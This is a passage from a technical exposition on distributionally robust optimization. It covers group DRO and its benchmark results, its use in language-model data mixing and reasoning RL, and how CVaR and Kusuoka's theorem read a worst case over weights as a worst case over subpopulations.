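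Groups may also be demographic. Diana and colleagues use the same worst-group objective as a standard of fairness, and contrast it with requiring equal error rates. Adding 2 to every loss in group A would make the mean losses of A and B equal, but it would not help anyone in B. It would not lower the worst-group loss either, so the worst-group objective does not favor it. Diana and colleagues also offer a relaxed version, which minimizes the average loss over the whole population while keeping every group's loss below a chosen limit. They note that a slightly higher limit sometimes allows a much lower overall error.

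Groups can overlap, as when one person belongs to a group defined by race and another defined by gender. The formulas for the worst case and the envelope stay the same, but the worst-group loss can now fall below the population mean. This can't happen when the groups are disjoint and cover everyone, because mixing them in their actual shares gives P. With overlapping groups, P may not be in the set. Suppose one group is A and the other contains everyone except the person with a loss of 8. Together they cover all ten people, and both have a mean loss of 2, so the worst-group loss is 2 although the population mean is 2.6. Adding the whole population as another group prevents this.

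Another way to handle several attributes is to make a group for each combination, but the number of groups then grows quickly. Sagawa and colleagues tried this on CelebA with 64 groups. They replaced gender with a related attribute, wearing lipstick, and added four attributes they did not suspect, such as eyeglasses and smiling. Accuracy on the worst of the four original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when they used the correct groups and 37.8% for ordinary training. The method evidently tolerates some error in the choice of groups, at least when one attribute is a good substitute for the right one.

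No choice of q changes the composition of a group. Suppose a future population still has 70% of its members in A, but half of A now resembles the member with a loss of 8 and the other half has a loss of 1. The mean loss is then 0.7 × 4.5 + 0.3 × 4 = 4.35, which is above the supposed worst case of 4. In Waterbirds, the land backgrounds show bamboo forests and broadleaf forests. A test set whose land backgrounds are all bamboo forests is outside the ambiguity set, even if the four groups keep their shares. Some other ambiguity sets also allow shifts inside groups.

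### Training against the worst group

An obvious way to train is to find the worst group at each step and update the model on that group alone. Oren and colleagues had used a method of this kind, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable in some settings. Their own algorithm keeps a weight q_g for each group and changes it gradually. Each step has three parts:

1. Draw a group at random, draw an example from it, and compute the model's loss on that example.
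2. Multiply the group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a step size, and rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Adjust the model's parameters to reduce the loss on the example, by an amount proportional to the group's weight.

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) writes the weight update using the mean losses of all groups at once, which makes it easier to follow. In the example of the ten people, if A and B started with equal weights, η were 0.5 and the losses stayed at 2 and 4, the weight on B would be 0.73 after one update, 0.88 after two and 0.99 after five. During training the model also improves on B, so the difference between the groups' losses shrinks and each update changes the weights less.

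For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove that the error of the averaged parameters falls as 1/√T after T steps. Getting within ε of the best worst-group loss takes on the order of m² log m/ε² examples. Zhang and colleagues draw one example from every group at each step, which reduces this to m log m/ε², within a logarithmic factor of the theoretical minimum. These guarantees don't cover neural networks, whose losses are non-convex. In practice, the running time differed by less than 5% from that of ordinary training.

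An alternative that takes less computation is to fix the group weights beforehand, usually in inverse proportion to group size. If the loss is convex and some technical conditions hold, ordinary training on some fixed distribution in the set has the group DRO solution among its minimizers, but finding that distribution requires solving the group DRO problem. For non-convex losses, suitable weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues construct an example with two data points and one parameter in which the lowest achievable worst-case loss is 0.6, but every choice of fixed weights leads to a worst-case loss of 1.

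### When the training loss reaches zero

Modern neural networks often have enough parameters to fit every training example perfectly. If every training loss is 0, then E[r × loss] is 0 for every weight function r. The model then minimizes the average training loss, the worst-group training loss and the worst-case training loss over any ball of reweightings. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) traces this observation to Wen, Yu and Greiner in 2014.

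Many different models can have zero training loss, so training with different weights might still lead to different ones. Zhai and colleagues show that in some settings it does not. For a linear model with squared loss, one step of weighted training is

θ ← θ − η Σ q_i x_i (prediction for x_i − y_i)

The weight q_i changes how far example i moves the parameters, but the movement is always along the input x_i. The total movement from the starting point is therefore a linear combination of the inputs. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one such combination fits all the examples exactly, so every weighting that reaches zero loss from the same starting point ends at the same parameters.

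Zhai and colleagues extend the result to very wide neural networks, provided the weights settle at positive values. They also tested it on six images of handwritten digits and found that ordinary training and group DRO ended at the same parameters. *Contextures* (2025) states that the result also holds for momentum and for Adam, a popular training algorithm, as long as the training loss converges to zero.

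A model with zero training loss can still do badly on new examples, especially those from a small group. Diana and colleagues bound the difference between a group's training error and its true error by a quantity that shrinks roughly as 1/√n_g, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group. The size of the smallest group therefore determines how tight the guarantee on the worst-group error is.

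### Experiments on birds, faces and sentences

Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on Waterbirds and CelebA, and the language model BERT on MultiNLI. In each case they began with a pretrained network and compared average-loss training with group DRO. The table gives the test accuracy, in per cent, on the worst group:

| | Waterbirds: average-loss | Waterbirds: group DRO | CelebA: average-loss | CelebA: group DRO | MultiNLI: average-loss | MultiNLI: group DRO |
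|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard regularization | 60.0 | 76.9 | 41.1 | 41.1 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Strong penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 | 37.8 | 86.7 | – | – |
| Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 | 25.0 | 88.3 | 66.0 | 77.7 |
| Best tuned settings | 63.7 | 91.4 | 47.8 | 88.9 | 66.4 | 77.7 |

Under standard regularization, both methods reached a worst-group training accuracy of at least 99% on all three datasets. Their test results were the same or nearly the same on CelebA and MultiNLI, as expected from the zero-loss argument. On Waterbirds, however, group DRO was 17 percentage points better, although Sagawa and colleagues describe the two methods as performing similarly in this setting. The theory of Zhai and colleagues describes the limit of infinitely long training, so a real run can differ from it.

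The strong penalty adds λ times the sum of the squared parameters to the training loss. The usual λ is 0.0001. Raising it to 1 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA prevented the networks from fitting every example, so the two methods differed in which examples they fit. On CelebA, average-loss training fit the rare group poorly, and its worst-group accuracy was only 40.4% even on the training data. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 93.4% on the training data and 86.7% on the test data. Its average test accuracy was 93.5%, compared with 95.8% for average-loss training. On MultiNLI, stronger penalties did not help, but stopping training after three passes through the data did.

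The difference between 37.8% and 86.7% slightly overstates the benefit of group DRO, because the penalty also made average-loss training worse. With each method at its best settings, group DRO still does much better on CelebA, at 88.9% against 47.8% for average-loss training. Fixed weights came close to group DRO on the image datasets, with 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, but on MultiNLI they reached only 64.8%, less than average-loss training. Good settings were also easier to find on Waterbirds than they would be in practice, because its validation set has far more of the rare combinations than its training set.

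Even with a strong penalty, the smallest group in Waterbirds had a training accuracy 15.4 points above its test accuracy. For the largest group the difference was 1 point. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a correction for group size:

max over g of { mean training loss in g + C/√n_g }

A larger C makes the algorithm fit small groups more closely, to offset the larger losses expected for them on new data. The correction raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA, while average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. The best value of C on Waterbirds was 2. At 4, results improved for the small groups but worsened for the large ones. The corrected objective is still convex but no longer positively homogeneous, so the right C depends on the units of the loss.

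### The same benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Jeong, Kahng and Kim (2025) repeated the comparison in *Multi-Expert Distributionally Robust Optimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, with a strong penalty and five runs per method. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 39.2% with average-loss training and 85.7% with group DRO. On Waterbirds, the figures were 23.5% and 84.1%. These are very close to the original results.

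MEDRO, the method Jeong and colleagues propose, gives the network a separate final layer, or expert, for each of the m groups. It computes the loss of every expert on every group and minimizes the largest of these m² values, together with the loss of each expert on its own group. The m group distributions are unchanged, and the maximum is now also taken over experts, though Jeong and colleagues describe this as a larger uncertainty set. MEDRO's worst-group accuracy was 89.4% on CelebA and 86.3% on Waterbirds. Over eight datasets it averaged 69.5%, compared with 67.4% for group DRO and 68.7% for a method with fixed weights. Group DRO with several final layers but without the new objective averaged 67.8%, so most of the gain seems to come from the objective.

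Published results for group DRO on Waterbirds differ by more than the gaps between many competing methods. In *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) report 91.2% for a method that also regularizes the network's internal representations, and 78.6% for group DRO, a figure they took from a 2023 benchmark. Sagawa and colleagues had obtained 91.4% for group DRO, and *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) lists 91.6%. The newer method's apparent advantage on Waterbirds therefore depends on which group DRO result is used as the baseline. On CelebA, Park and colleagues report a smaller difference, with 91.4% for their method and 89.0% for group DRO.

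Waterbirds also has a weakness as a test, because the bird is usually in the centre of the picture and cropping removes much of the misleading background. *A²* (2026) reports 94.9% worst-group accuracy for a large pretrained image network that sees only the centre of each picture and uses no group labels during training. Results on one benchmark may not carry over to others. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) found that the best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, another image dataset.

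High worst-group accuracy doesn't guarantee reliable uncertainty estimates. Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, studied classifiers that return a set of possible labels, intended to contain the correct one 90% of the time. In one setting, an ordinary model's sets contained the correct label for 89% of all images but only 51% of images of waterbirds on land. Choosing a separate threshold for each group closed most of this gap, with or without robust training. Worst-group coverage differed between training methods by up to 36 percentage points with a single threshold, but by at most 2.4 points with separate thresholds. Group labels were more useful for setting thresholds than for training. In the main experiments, the networks' features were frozen and group DRO trained only the final layer, but training the whole network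 did not change the conclusion.

Group DRO has done worst when the test data come from environments absent from training. Jeong and colleagues list results from the WILDS benchmark. On its tissue images, group DRO had a test accuracy of 68.4%, compared with 70.8% for average-loss training and 84.2% for average-loss training with pretraining. On its photographs from wildlife cameras, group DRO scored 23.9 and average-loss training scored 31.0 on a measure that combines precision and recall. Group DRO's guarantee covers only mixtures of the training environments, and a new environment may not be one.

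### Group DRO in language-model training

In language models, the groups are often sources of text. DoReMi, which Xie and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses group DRO to decide how much text to take from each source. *Data Mixing Agent* (2025) describes the method as training a reference model, then training a second small model with group DRO and using its group weights to set the mixture for the final model. The adversary uses excess loss, the amount by which the second model's loss exceeds the reference model's. If it used ordinary loss, a source that is hard for any model could take most of the weight. Zhang and colleagues discuss this problem for group DRO in general and propose averaging the k largest group losses instead of using only the largest.

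DoReMi can be compute-intensive and unstable. *DomainPilot* (2026) puts DoReMi's total compute at three times that of ordinary training. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) reports that the learned weights can oscillate considerably when the model sees each text only once.

Researchers have also applied group DRO to reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for correct answers. Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task GRPO*, treat each type of reasoning task as a group. When they optimized strictly for the worst task, nearly all the weight went to one task at a time, and an arithmetic task called Countdown was almost ignored. They also could not use the training loss to set the weights, because GRPO, the method they started from, compares several answers to the same prompt, and its loss can be zero both when all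 the answers are right and when all are wrong. Their algorithm instead sets the weights using the rewards and how quickly each task is improving. It raised worst-task accuracy by 16 to 28 percentage points over GRPO, and by 6 points over a stronger method, DAPO.

In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) group prompts by difficulty, measured by how often the model has recently found a correct answer in eight attempts, and update the groups as the model improves. Giving more weight to difficult groups increased the share of problems solved within eight attempts by about 10.6% relative to GRPO, averaged over three model sizes. The training objective is that of group DRO, but the groups are not named in the sense used here, because the model's own performance determines which prompts belong to them.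 Sorting the ten people by their losses in the same way could put the person with a loss of 8 in a group alone, which would make the worst-group loss 8.

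## Why can a worst case over weights be read as a worst case over subpopulations?

Capping the weights is equivalent to setting a minimum size for a subpopulation. CVaR at level α is therefore a worst case over subpopulations, although it is defined only in terms of losses. A theorem in Kusuoka's *On Law Invariant Coherent Risk Measures* (2001) extends this reading, under some technical conditions, to every law-invariant coherent risk measure, including the worst cases over chi-squared and KL balls.

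### A cap on the weights is a minimum size

In *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020) prove each direction of the equivalence separately. They state it for the distribution of a model's inputs, but the argument works for any distribution.

The first direction follows from the definition of a subpopulation. If P = aQ + (1 − a)Q′, where the share a is at least α, then aQ gives no person more probability than P does, so r ≤ 1/a ≤ 1/α.

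For the other direction, suppose that r never exceeds 1/α. Remove a fraction α of the population in the proportions of Q, and rescale what remains:

Q′ = (P − αQ)/(1 − α)

Relative to P, the weights of this remainder are

r′ = (1 − αr)/(1 − α)

The weights of the remainder Q′, (1 − αr)/(1 − α), are non-negative because αr is at most 1, and they have mean 1 because r does. Q′ is therefore a valid distribution. Rearranging its definition gives P = αQ + (1 − α)Q′, so Q is a subpopulation of P with share α.

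With α = 0.3, the three people with losses of 8, 5 and 4 can each have a weight of 10/3. In the remainder, those three have a weight of 0 and the other seven people each have a weight of 10/7, so its mean loss is 9/7. Mixing the two parts gives the population mean, 0.3 × 17/3 + 0.7 × 9/7 = 2.6. If the person with a loss of 8 had a weight of 5, their weight in the remainder would have to be (1 − 1.5)/0.7, or about −0.71, because the supposed subpopulation would contain more of that person than the population does.

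The first direction started from a share of at least α, while the second produces a share of exactly α. These conditions agree because Q describes a subpopulation's composition, not its size. Counting each member of group B as two thirds of a member reduces the group's share from 0.3 to 0.2 without changing its composition, so the same Q describes a subpopulation of either size.

The CVaR envelope at level α thus contains exactly the subpopulations that make up at least α of the population, and CVaR is the highest mean loss among them. For the ten people, no subpopulation that makes up at least 30% of the total has a mean loss above 5.67.

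### Fractions of people

A subpopulation in this sense can be selected at random rather than being a fixed subset. Suppose each person is included with probability αr, which the cap keeps between 0 and 1. This selects a fraction α of the population on average, and the people selected are distributed according to Q. Duchi and colleagues use a function with values between 0 and 1 in the same role when they rewrite the worst case as a training objective.

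Fractions matter when α does not correspond to a whole number of people. At α = 0.35, the lottery includes the worst-off three people for certain and the person with a loss of 3 half the time, which gives the CVaR of 5.29 found earlier. Ang and colleagues obtain such weights by mixing two clean subsets, here the worst three people and the worst four. If only clean subsets were allowed, the smallest would have four people, and the worst case would be an average loss of 5. In a population of a thousand, 35% is exactly 350 people, so no fraction is needed.

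At α = 0.3, the worst case consists of exactly three of the ten people, with no fractions. There are 120 ways to choose these three, and every weight function in the CVaR envelope is a mixture of the weight functions of the 120 trios. CVaR at 0.3 is therefore the worst-group loss that group DRO would use for these 120 overlapping groups. With 100 people, there would be about 3 × 10²⁵ groups of 30, but listing them is unnecessary because sorting the losses finds the worst one.

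The chi-squared adversary's weights also describe a subpopulation. At radius 7/3 the largest weight is 4.81, so the subpopulation is 1/4.81, or about 21%, of the population. The lottery admits the person with a loss of 8 for certain, and the people with losses of 5, 4 and 3 with probabilities of 52%, 36% and 20%. But the chi-squared ball does not contain every subpopulation of this size, because the worst one has a mean loss of 6.41, which is higher than the ball's worst case of 6.08. A single minimum size therefore describes CVaR but not the chi-squared ball, which requires several sizes at once.

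### Kusuoka's theorem

Kusuoka showed how to combine the sizes. If R is a law-invariant coherent risk measure that satisfies a continuity condition known as the Fatou property, and P is non-atomic, there is a collection Λ for which

R(X) = sup over λ in Λ of ∫ CVaR_α(X) dλ(α)

Each λ divides a total weight of 1 among tail sizes α. The integral is the resulting weighted average of CVaR values, and the supremum is the worst such average over the allowed λ. Conversely, every expression of this form is a law-invariant coherent risk measure with the Fatou property.

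The proof starts from the observation in *Uniqueness of Kusuoka Representations* (Pichler and Shapiro, 2012) that if R is law-invariant, its envelope must stay the same when equally likely people exchange weights. For example, an envelope that contains the weights of group B must also contain weights of 10/3 on the people with losses of 8, 5 and 4. The adversary can therefore rearrange any set of weights in the envelope, and it gains most by matching the largest weight with the largest loss, the second largest weight with the second largest loss, and so on. If someone had a larger weight than a person with a larger loss, swapping their weights would raise the weighted average.

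In this order, the weights never increase from the worst-off person to the best-off. If we draw them as a bar chart and cut it into horizontal slices, each slice has a constant height and covers everyone from the worst-off person to some cutoff. The average loss over such a slice is a CVaR, so the expected loss under the weights is a weighted average of CVaR values. Taking the supremum over all the weight functions in the envelope gives the theorem.

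For the chi-squared adversary, the bars have heights of 4.81, 2.50, 1.73 and 0.96, followed by six zeros. The bottom slice, up to 0.96, covers the four worst-off people and contains 4 × 0.957/10, or about 38%, of the total weight. The slice from 0.96 to 1.73 covers three people and contains 23%. The slice from 1.73 to 2.50 covers two people and contains 15%, and the remaining 23% is above 2.50, where only the person with a loss of 8 has any weight. The mean losses of these four tails are 5, 5.67, 6.5 and 8, so the weighted average is

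0.231 × 8 + 0.154 × 6.5 + 0.231 × 5.67 + 0.383 × 5 ≈ 6.08

which is the worst-case loss of the chi-squared ball. The same slicing works for the other two adversaries:

| Tail | Mean loss | CVaR at 0.3 | Chi-squared, radius 7/3 | KL, radius 1.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-off person | 8 | 0% | 23% | 59% |
| Worst two | 6.5 | 0% | 15% | 11% |
| Worst three | 5.67 | 100% | 23% | 9% |
| Worst four | 5 | 0% | 38% | 10% |
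| All ten | 2.6 | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| Worst-case expected loss | | 5.67 | 6.08 | 6.72 |

The KL adversary puts most of its weight on one person, but 11% on the ordinary average. The chi-squared adversary puts the largest share of its weight on a tail of four people, one more than in the group used to set the radius.

Li and colleagues give a formula for the total of the slices in tails of size α or smaller. It is E[(r − q)₊], where q is the smallest weight that at most a fraction α of the people exceed. With α = 0.2, q is 1.73 and the total is (3.09 + 0.77)/10, or about 39%, which is the sum of the two top slices.

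### Why one average is not always enough

CVaR always puts all the weight on the tail of size α, while the chi-squared ball divides the weight differently depending on the losses. If three people out of ten have a loss of 1 and the rest have a loss of 0, the adversary puts all its weight on those three, and the worst case is 1. If only one person has a loss of 1, the adversary puts 51% of its weight on that person and spreads the other 49% evenly over all ten, so the worst case is about 0.56.

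Kusuoka showed that a single division is sufficient exactly when the risk measure is additive for comonotone losses, which are sets of losses that never rank two people in opposite orders. The two cases above meet this definition if the one person with a loss of 1 in the second case is also one of the three in the first. The chi-squared worst case of their summed losses is about 1.41, which is less than 1 + 0.56, so this measure is not additive and needs the supremum.

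Fröhlich and Williamson focus on spectral risk measures, the ones that need only one average. They note that authors with different motivations have rediscovered this class many times. These measures are easier to interpret because how they divide weight among tail sizes is fixed before anyone sees the losses. With a chi-squared ball, the modeller fixes only the radius and learns how the weight is divided after seeing the losses.

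The collection Λ is not unique. The mean of a larger tail never exceeds the mean of a smaller one, so CVaR at 0.3 stays the same if we add the division that puts everything on the worst four people. Pichler and Shapiro prove that a smallest closed collection always exists. For CVaR at 0.3, it contains only the division that puts everything on the worst 30%.

### What non-atomic means, and what a finite sample needs

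A distribution is non-atomic if every event with positive probability contains an event with smaller but still positive probability. The height of a randomly chosen adult, treated as a continuous quantity, has such a distribution. The distribution over the ten people does not meet this condition, because each person has probability one tenth and cannot be divided into smaller events. The theorem needs the condition because its proof moves weights freely between parts of the population, which requires parts of matching size.

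Equal probabilities can replace the condition. Pichler and Shapiro show that when a sample has n equally likely points, every law-invariant coherent risk measure on it still has Kusuoka's form, since any two points can exchange weights. *On the Coherent Risk Measure Representations in the Discrete Probability Spaces* (Uğurlu, 2014) shows that only the tails of size 1/n, 2/n and so on are needed. CVaR at a size in between is a weighted average of CVaR at the two nearest sizes. At 0.35, for instance, it is three sevenths of CVaR at 0.3 plus four sevenths of CVaR at 0.4, which is again 5.29.

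The finite version also lets us compare two models. Suppose the first model's mean loss over its worst k people is no higher than the second's for every k. Uğurlu's argument then shows that every law-invariant coherent risk measure assigns the first model a risk no higher than the second's. This is because the first model's losses are no larger, person by person, than some average of rearrangements of the second model's losses. Each rearrangement has the same risk as the second model's original losses, and by convexity, averaging them cannot raise that risk.

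Suppose a new model lowers the loss of 8 to 7 and raises the loss of 4 to 5. The largest loss and the mean of the two largest both fall, while the means of all larger tails stay the same. CVaR at 0.3 remains 5.67, and the chi-squared worst case falls from 6.08 to 5.82. No law-invariant coherent risk measure increases, although the mean loss of group B rises from 4 to 4.33.

The theorem can fail when the records have unequal probabilities. Suppose that a dataset contains only two records, one for group A with probability 0.7 and one for group B with probability 0.3, and that R is the loss of B. This rule is coherent. It is also law-invariant, because the probability of 0.3 identifies group B just as a label would, so two different assignments of losses to these records never have the same distribution. If A has a loss of 1 and B has a loss of 0, R is 0. But every average of CVaR values is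 at least the mean loss, which is 0.7, so R cannot have Kusuoka's form. Pichler and Shapiro credit Georg Pflug and Werner Römisch with an earlier two-point example and construct a wider class of such rules.

*Kusuoka representations of coherent risk measures in general probability spaces* (2015) describes the measures that avoid this problem. They include every law-invariant measure that has a coherent extension to a family of losses covering all finite discrete distributions. CVaR and the f-divergence balls meet this requirement because their formulas apply to samples of any size and with any probabilities, but the rule that picks out a record with a probability of 0.3 does not meet it.

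### The machine-learning version

Li and colleagues restate the theorem in terms of model performance. They start with losses averaged over people who share chosen attributes, and take the worst mean of these losses over subpopulations of at least a given size. They then average the results over a distribution λ of sizes and take the least favourable λ from a chosen class. Their Theorem 5 states that every measure of this kind is coherent and law-invariant and satisfies two mild regularity conditions. If P is non-atomic, every risk measure with those properties is also a worst case over subpopulations of varying size.

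Li and colleagues say that their proof is not new. They include it because it explicitly constructs the distribution of sizes, and the slicing formula comes from that construction. They regard non-atomicity as a mild assumption, since one can usually replace the underlying probability space with the interval from 0 to 1. For the ten people, each person becomes a segment of length 0.1, which can be divided further. They also write that their measure can represent any worst case over distributions that reweight P. This claim is too broad, because the worst-group loss for A and B is such a worst case and is not law-invariant.

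Proposition 6 applies the theorem to a family of measures with an order k above 1:

ρ_k(X) = min over η of { η + (1/α) × E[(X − η)₊^k]^(1/k) }

For k = 2, this is the dual formula for a chi-squared ball, with 1/α in place of √(1 + ρ). The weights satisfy the L² bound E[r²] ≤ 1/α². A radius of 7/3 corresponds to α ≈ 0.55, but the ball contains group B, which has a share of only 0.3. α is a minimum subpopulation size only when k = 1, where the formula gives CVaR.

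Proposition 6 also states which distributions of sizes the adversary may use. A person's weight is the sum of λ(a)/a over all the tails that include the person, where λ(a) is the part of the total on the tail of size a. For k = 2, the proposition allows every λ for which the mean square of these weights is at most 1/α². This condition sets no lower limit on the size of a tail. Suppose that the adversary puts a fraction t of its total on the worst-off fraction a of the population and the rest on the ordinary average. The variance of the weights is then t²(1/a − 1), so t can be as large as √(ρa/(1 − a)). With ρ = 7/3 this gives:

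| Size of the tail, a | Largest fraction on the tail, t | Share of the resulting subpopulation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 51% | 17.9% |
| 1% | 15% | 6.2% |
| 0.1% | 4.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.01% | 1.5% | 0.65% |

The last column is 1 divided by the largest weight, and it approaches zero as the tail shrinks. An L² bound therefore allows arbitrarily small subpopulations, as Li and colleagues point out, whereas the cap behind CVaR at 0.3 allows none below 30%. In a finite sample, the smallest possible tail is one person. With ten people, a chi-squared ball of radius 7/3 contains no subpopulation smaller than 17.9%, but with a thousand people the same ball contains some as small as 2.0%. A modeller who treats the radius as a minimum subpopulation size will therefore be wrong by a factor that depends on the sample.

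### A size, but no name

Most people understand a share of the population, while a radius of 7/3 means little to a doctor or a regulator. Li and colleagues give this ease of interpretation as an advantage of their measure. They suggest that a modeller can often choose α from first principles, for example by asking for good performance on every subpopulation that makes up at least 20% of the data.

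They also reverse the question by fixing the highest acceptable loss, rather than the size, and looking for the smallest α at which CVaR stays within it. For the ten people and a limit of 5, the answer is 40%, so every subpopulation with at least 40% of the people has a mean loss of 5 or less. With a limit of 4, the answer is 53%, so some subpopulations that contain a majority of the people have a mean loss above 4, even though the overall mean is 2.6.

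A divergence ball also bounds the mean loss of every subpopulation above a certain size, because the ball contains a CVaR envelope. A chi-squared ball of radius ρ contains every subpopulation with a share of at least 1/(1 + ρ), and a KL ball contains every one with a share of at least e^(−ρ). With the radii used here, both thresholds are 30%, so no subpopulation with a share of at least 30% has a mean loss above 6.08 using the chi-squared ball, or 6.72 using the KL ball. Both bounds are looser than the 5.67 from CVaR because the balls also guard against smaller subpopulations.

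Training can use this information about size without any group labels. Duchi and Namkoong study two simple problems, estimating a mean and fitting a linear regression, with data from a hidden mixture of populations. As they increase the robustness parameter, the estimate moves from the minimizer of the average loss towards the minimizer of the worst-off population's loss.

This reading identifies the worst-off subpopulation only by its losses. CVaR at 0.3, for example, selects the people with losses of 8, 5 and 4. Describing them in any other way requires their records, and even then they may have no common description, since they come from both groups. The worst-off half of the population is not a definite set of people, because it consists of the four people with losses of 8, 5, 4 and 3 and any one of the six with a loss of 1, or a sixth of each of those six.

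The selection also changes with the model. If further training reduced the loss of 8 to 2 and left the others unchanged, the worst-off three people would be exactly the members of group B, and CVaR at 0.3 would fall from 5.67 to 4, their mean loss. A report that gave only the size and mean loss of the worst-off 30% would not show that the people in it had changed, or that all of them now belonged to one demographic group.

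## If both are worst cases over subpopulations, what still separates them?

### Exchanging two losses

Suppose the person in group A with a loss of 8 swaps losses with the person in group B with a loss of 5. The same ten losses remain, so the population mean is still 2.6, CVaR at 0.3 is still 5.67, and the worst cases over the chi-squared and KL balls are still 6.08 and 6.72. But group B now has losses of 3, 4 and 8, so the worst-group loss rises from 4 to 5.

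Law invariance explains this difference, whereas coherence cannot, because all of these measures are coherent. For each of the 120 possible trios, the CVaR envelope at 0.3 contains a weighting that puts 10/3 on each member, so after the exchange the adversary can move the weight to the people who now bear the large losses. The envelope of the worst-group loss contains such a weighting only for group B. However we assign the ten losses to people, CVaR stays the same, while the worst-group loss ranges from 2.67, when B has losses of 1, 3 and 4, to 5.67, when B has losses of 4, 5 and 8.

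Some exchanges leave the worst-group loss unchanged too. If the person with a loss of 8 exchanges losses with another member of A, the mean of A is still 2. *Partial Law Invariance and Risk Measures* (Shen, Van Oosten and Wang, 2024) describes a property that covers both cases and credits it to Ruodu Wang and Johanna Ziegel. The modeller lists some distributions, and the measure must give the same number to any two assignments of losses that are identically distributed under every distribution on the list. If the list contains only P, this is law invariance, and anyone may exchange losses with anyone else without changing the measure. If the list contains the distributions of A and B, the worst-group loss has the property, and only members of the same group may exchange losses freely.

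### The cost of ignoring who bears the loss

A modeller may want a guarantee for named groups but use a law-invariant measure, for instance because the data have no group labels. The measure must be at least as large as the worst-group loss for every assignment of losses. CVaR at the share of the smallest group is, because each group is a subpopulation of at least that size. No law-invariant measure with this guarantee can be smaller.

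To see why, let p be the smallest group's share and X any assignment of losses. Rearrange the losses so that the worst fraction p of them falls on the smallest group, and call the result X′. Then

R(X) = R(X′) ≥ worst-group loss of X′ ≥ CVaR_p(X)

The equality follows from law invariance, and the first inequality is the guarantee. The second inequality holds because the smallest group now has a mean loss of exactly CVaR_p(X). The argument does not use the axioms of coherence, so dropping them would not give a smaller bound.

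For the ten people, the smallest bound is 5.67 and the worst-group loss is 4. The bound is 1.67 higher because it ignores who has which loss. A law-invariant measure must cover the case where the losses of 8, 5 and 4 all fall on group B, even when the labels would show that the person with a loss of 8 is in A.

The argument requires that the losses can be rearranged, which is always possible when P is non-atomic or when all data points have equal weight and each group consists of whole points. Otherwise, the argument can fail. Suppose a dataset has three records, two from A with probabilities 0.6 and 0.1 and one from B with probability 0.3. No two different assignments of losses to these records have the same distribution, so every measure is law-invariant, including the worst-group loss. If the record with probability 0.1 has a loss of 7 and the others have zero loss, the worst-group loss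 is 1, but CVaR at 0.3 is 2.33.

### A missing condition in a published lemma

Lemma 3 in the paper by Li and colleagues does not account for this difference. The lemma, which they attribute to a textbook by Alexander Shapiro and colleagues, equates two collections of risk measures. The first contains every coherent, law-invariant measure that satisfies two regularity conditions. The second contains every worst-case expectation over a nonempty class of distributions whose weight functions satisfy a moment condition.

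One direction is correct, since every measure in the first collection is a worst-case expectation. The other is false as worded, and group DRO is a counterexample when the class contains only the distributions of A and B. Their weights never exceed 10/3, so the moment condition holds, and the worst case over them is coherent. But the exchange above raises this worst case from 4 to 5, so it is not law-invariant. Replacing each person with a segment of length 0.1 makes P non-atomic, and the counterexample still holds.

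The lemma can be repaired either by deleting "law-invariant" from the first collection, which leaves the envelope theorem, or by requiring the class of distributions to be closed under rearrangement. Shen and colleagues define this closure for sets of random variables, calling a set law-invariant if it contains every variable with the same distribution as one of its members. For weight functions, this means that a class containing the weights of group B must also contain the same weights on every other trio. For equally weighted points or a non-atomic P, this condition is enough to make the worst case law-invariant.

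The error does not affect Li and colleagues' main theorem, which explicitly requires law invariance when it represents a risk measure through subpopulation sizes. But it also appears in their claim that the measure can represent "any worst-case performance over distribution shifts". Contrary to what a reader could conclude from that claim, no choice of subpopulation sizes reproduces group DRO, because any average of CVaR values, and any worst case over such averages, stays the same when the 8 and the 5 are swapped. Li and colleagues can make identity matter by averaging losses over people who share an attribute before they apply the measure, but the lemma concerns the measure itself.

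### When every loss is 0 or 1

If a classifier is scored only on whether each prediction is right, a law-invariant measure can depend only on the error rate. An error has a loss of 1 and a correct prediction a loss of 0, so the error rate determines the entire distribution of losses.

When people are weighted equally, a coherent measure also cannot give a better (lower) score to the classifier with more errors. Suppose we rearrange the more accurate classifier's errors so that they all fall on people for whom the other also errs. By law invariance, its score stays the same. Its loss is now no larger than the other's for any person, so by monotonicity its score is no larger than the other's.

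The score rises with every additional error until it reaches 1. Suppose the adversary has chosen its worst weights for some classifier. If any weight remains on a person with a correct prediction, an error for that person would raise the weighted average, and by law invariance an additional error for anyone else would raise the score by at least as much. Otherwise, all the weight is on errors and the score is already 1. With one error among the ten people, CVaR at 0.3 is 0.33, the chi-squared value is 0.56 and the KL value is 0.75. With two errors they are 0.67, 0.81 and 0.92, and with three or more they are all 1.

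Hu and colleagues proved this for f-divergence balls in 2018 (Theorem 1). They call the worst-case expected loss over the ball the adversarial risk. A classifier whose adversarial risk is below 1 has a lower adversarial risk than another classifier exactly when it has a lower error rate. If a classifier's adversarial risk equals 1, so does that of every classifier with the same or a higher error rate. The theorem holds for the true distribution and for a finite sample, with no restriction on the models. In practice, choosing the strength of regularization by the adversarial error on held-out data therefore amounts to choosing it by the ordinary error.

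Three classifiers for the ten people show what the error rate leaves out:

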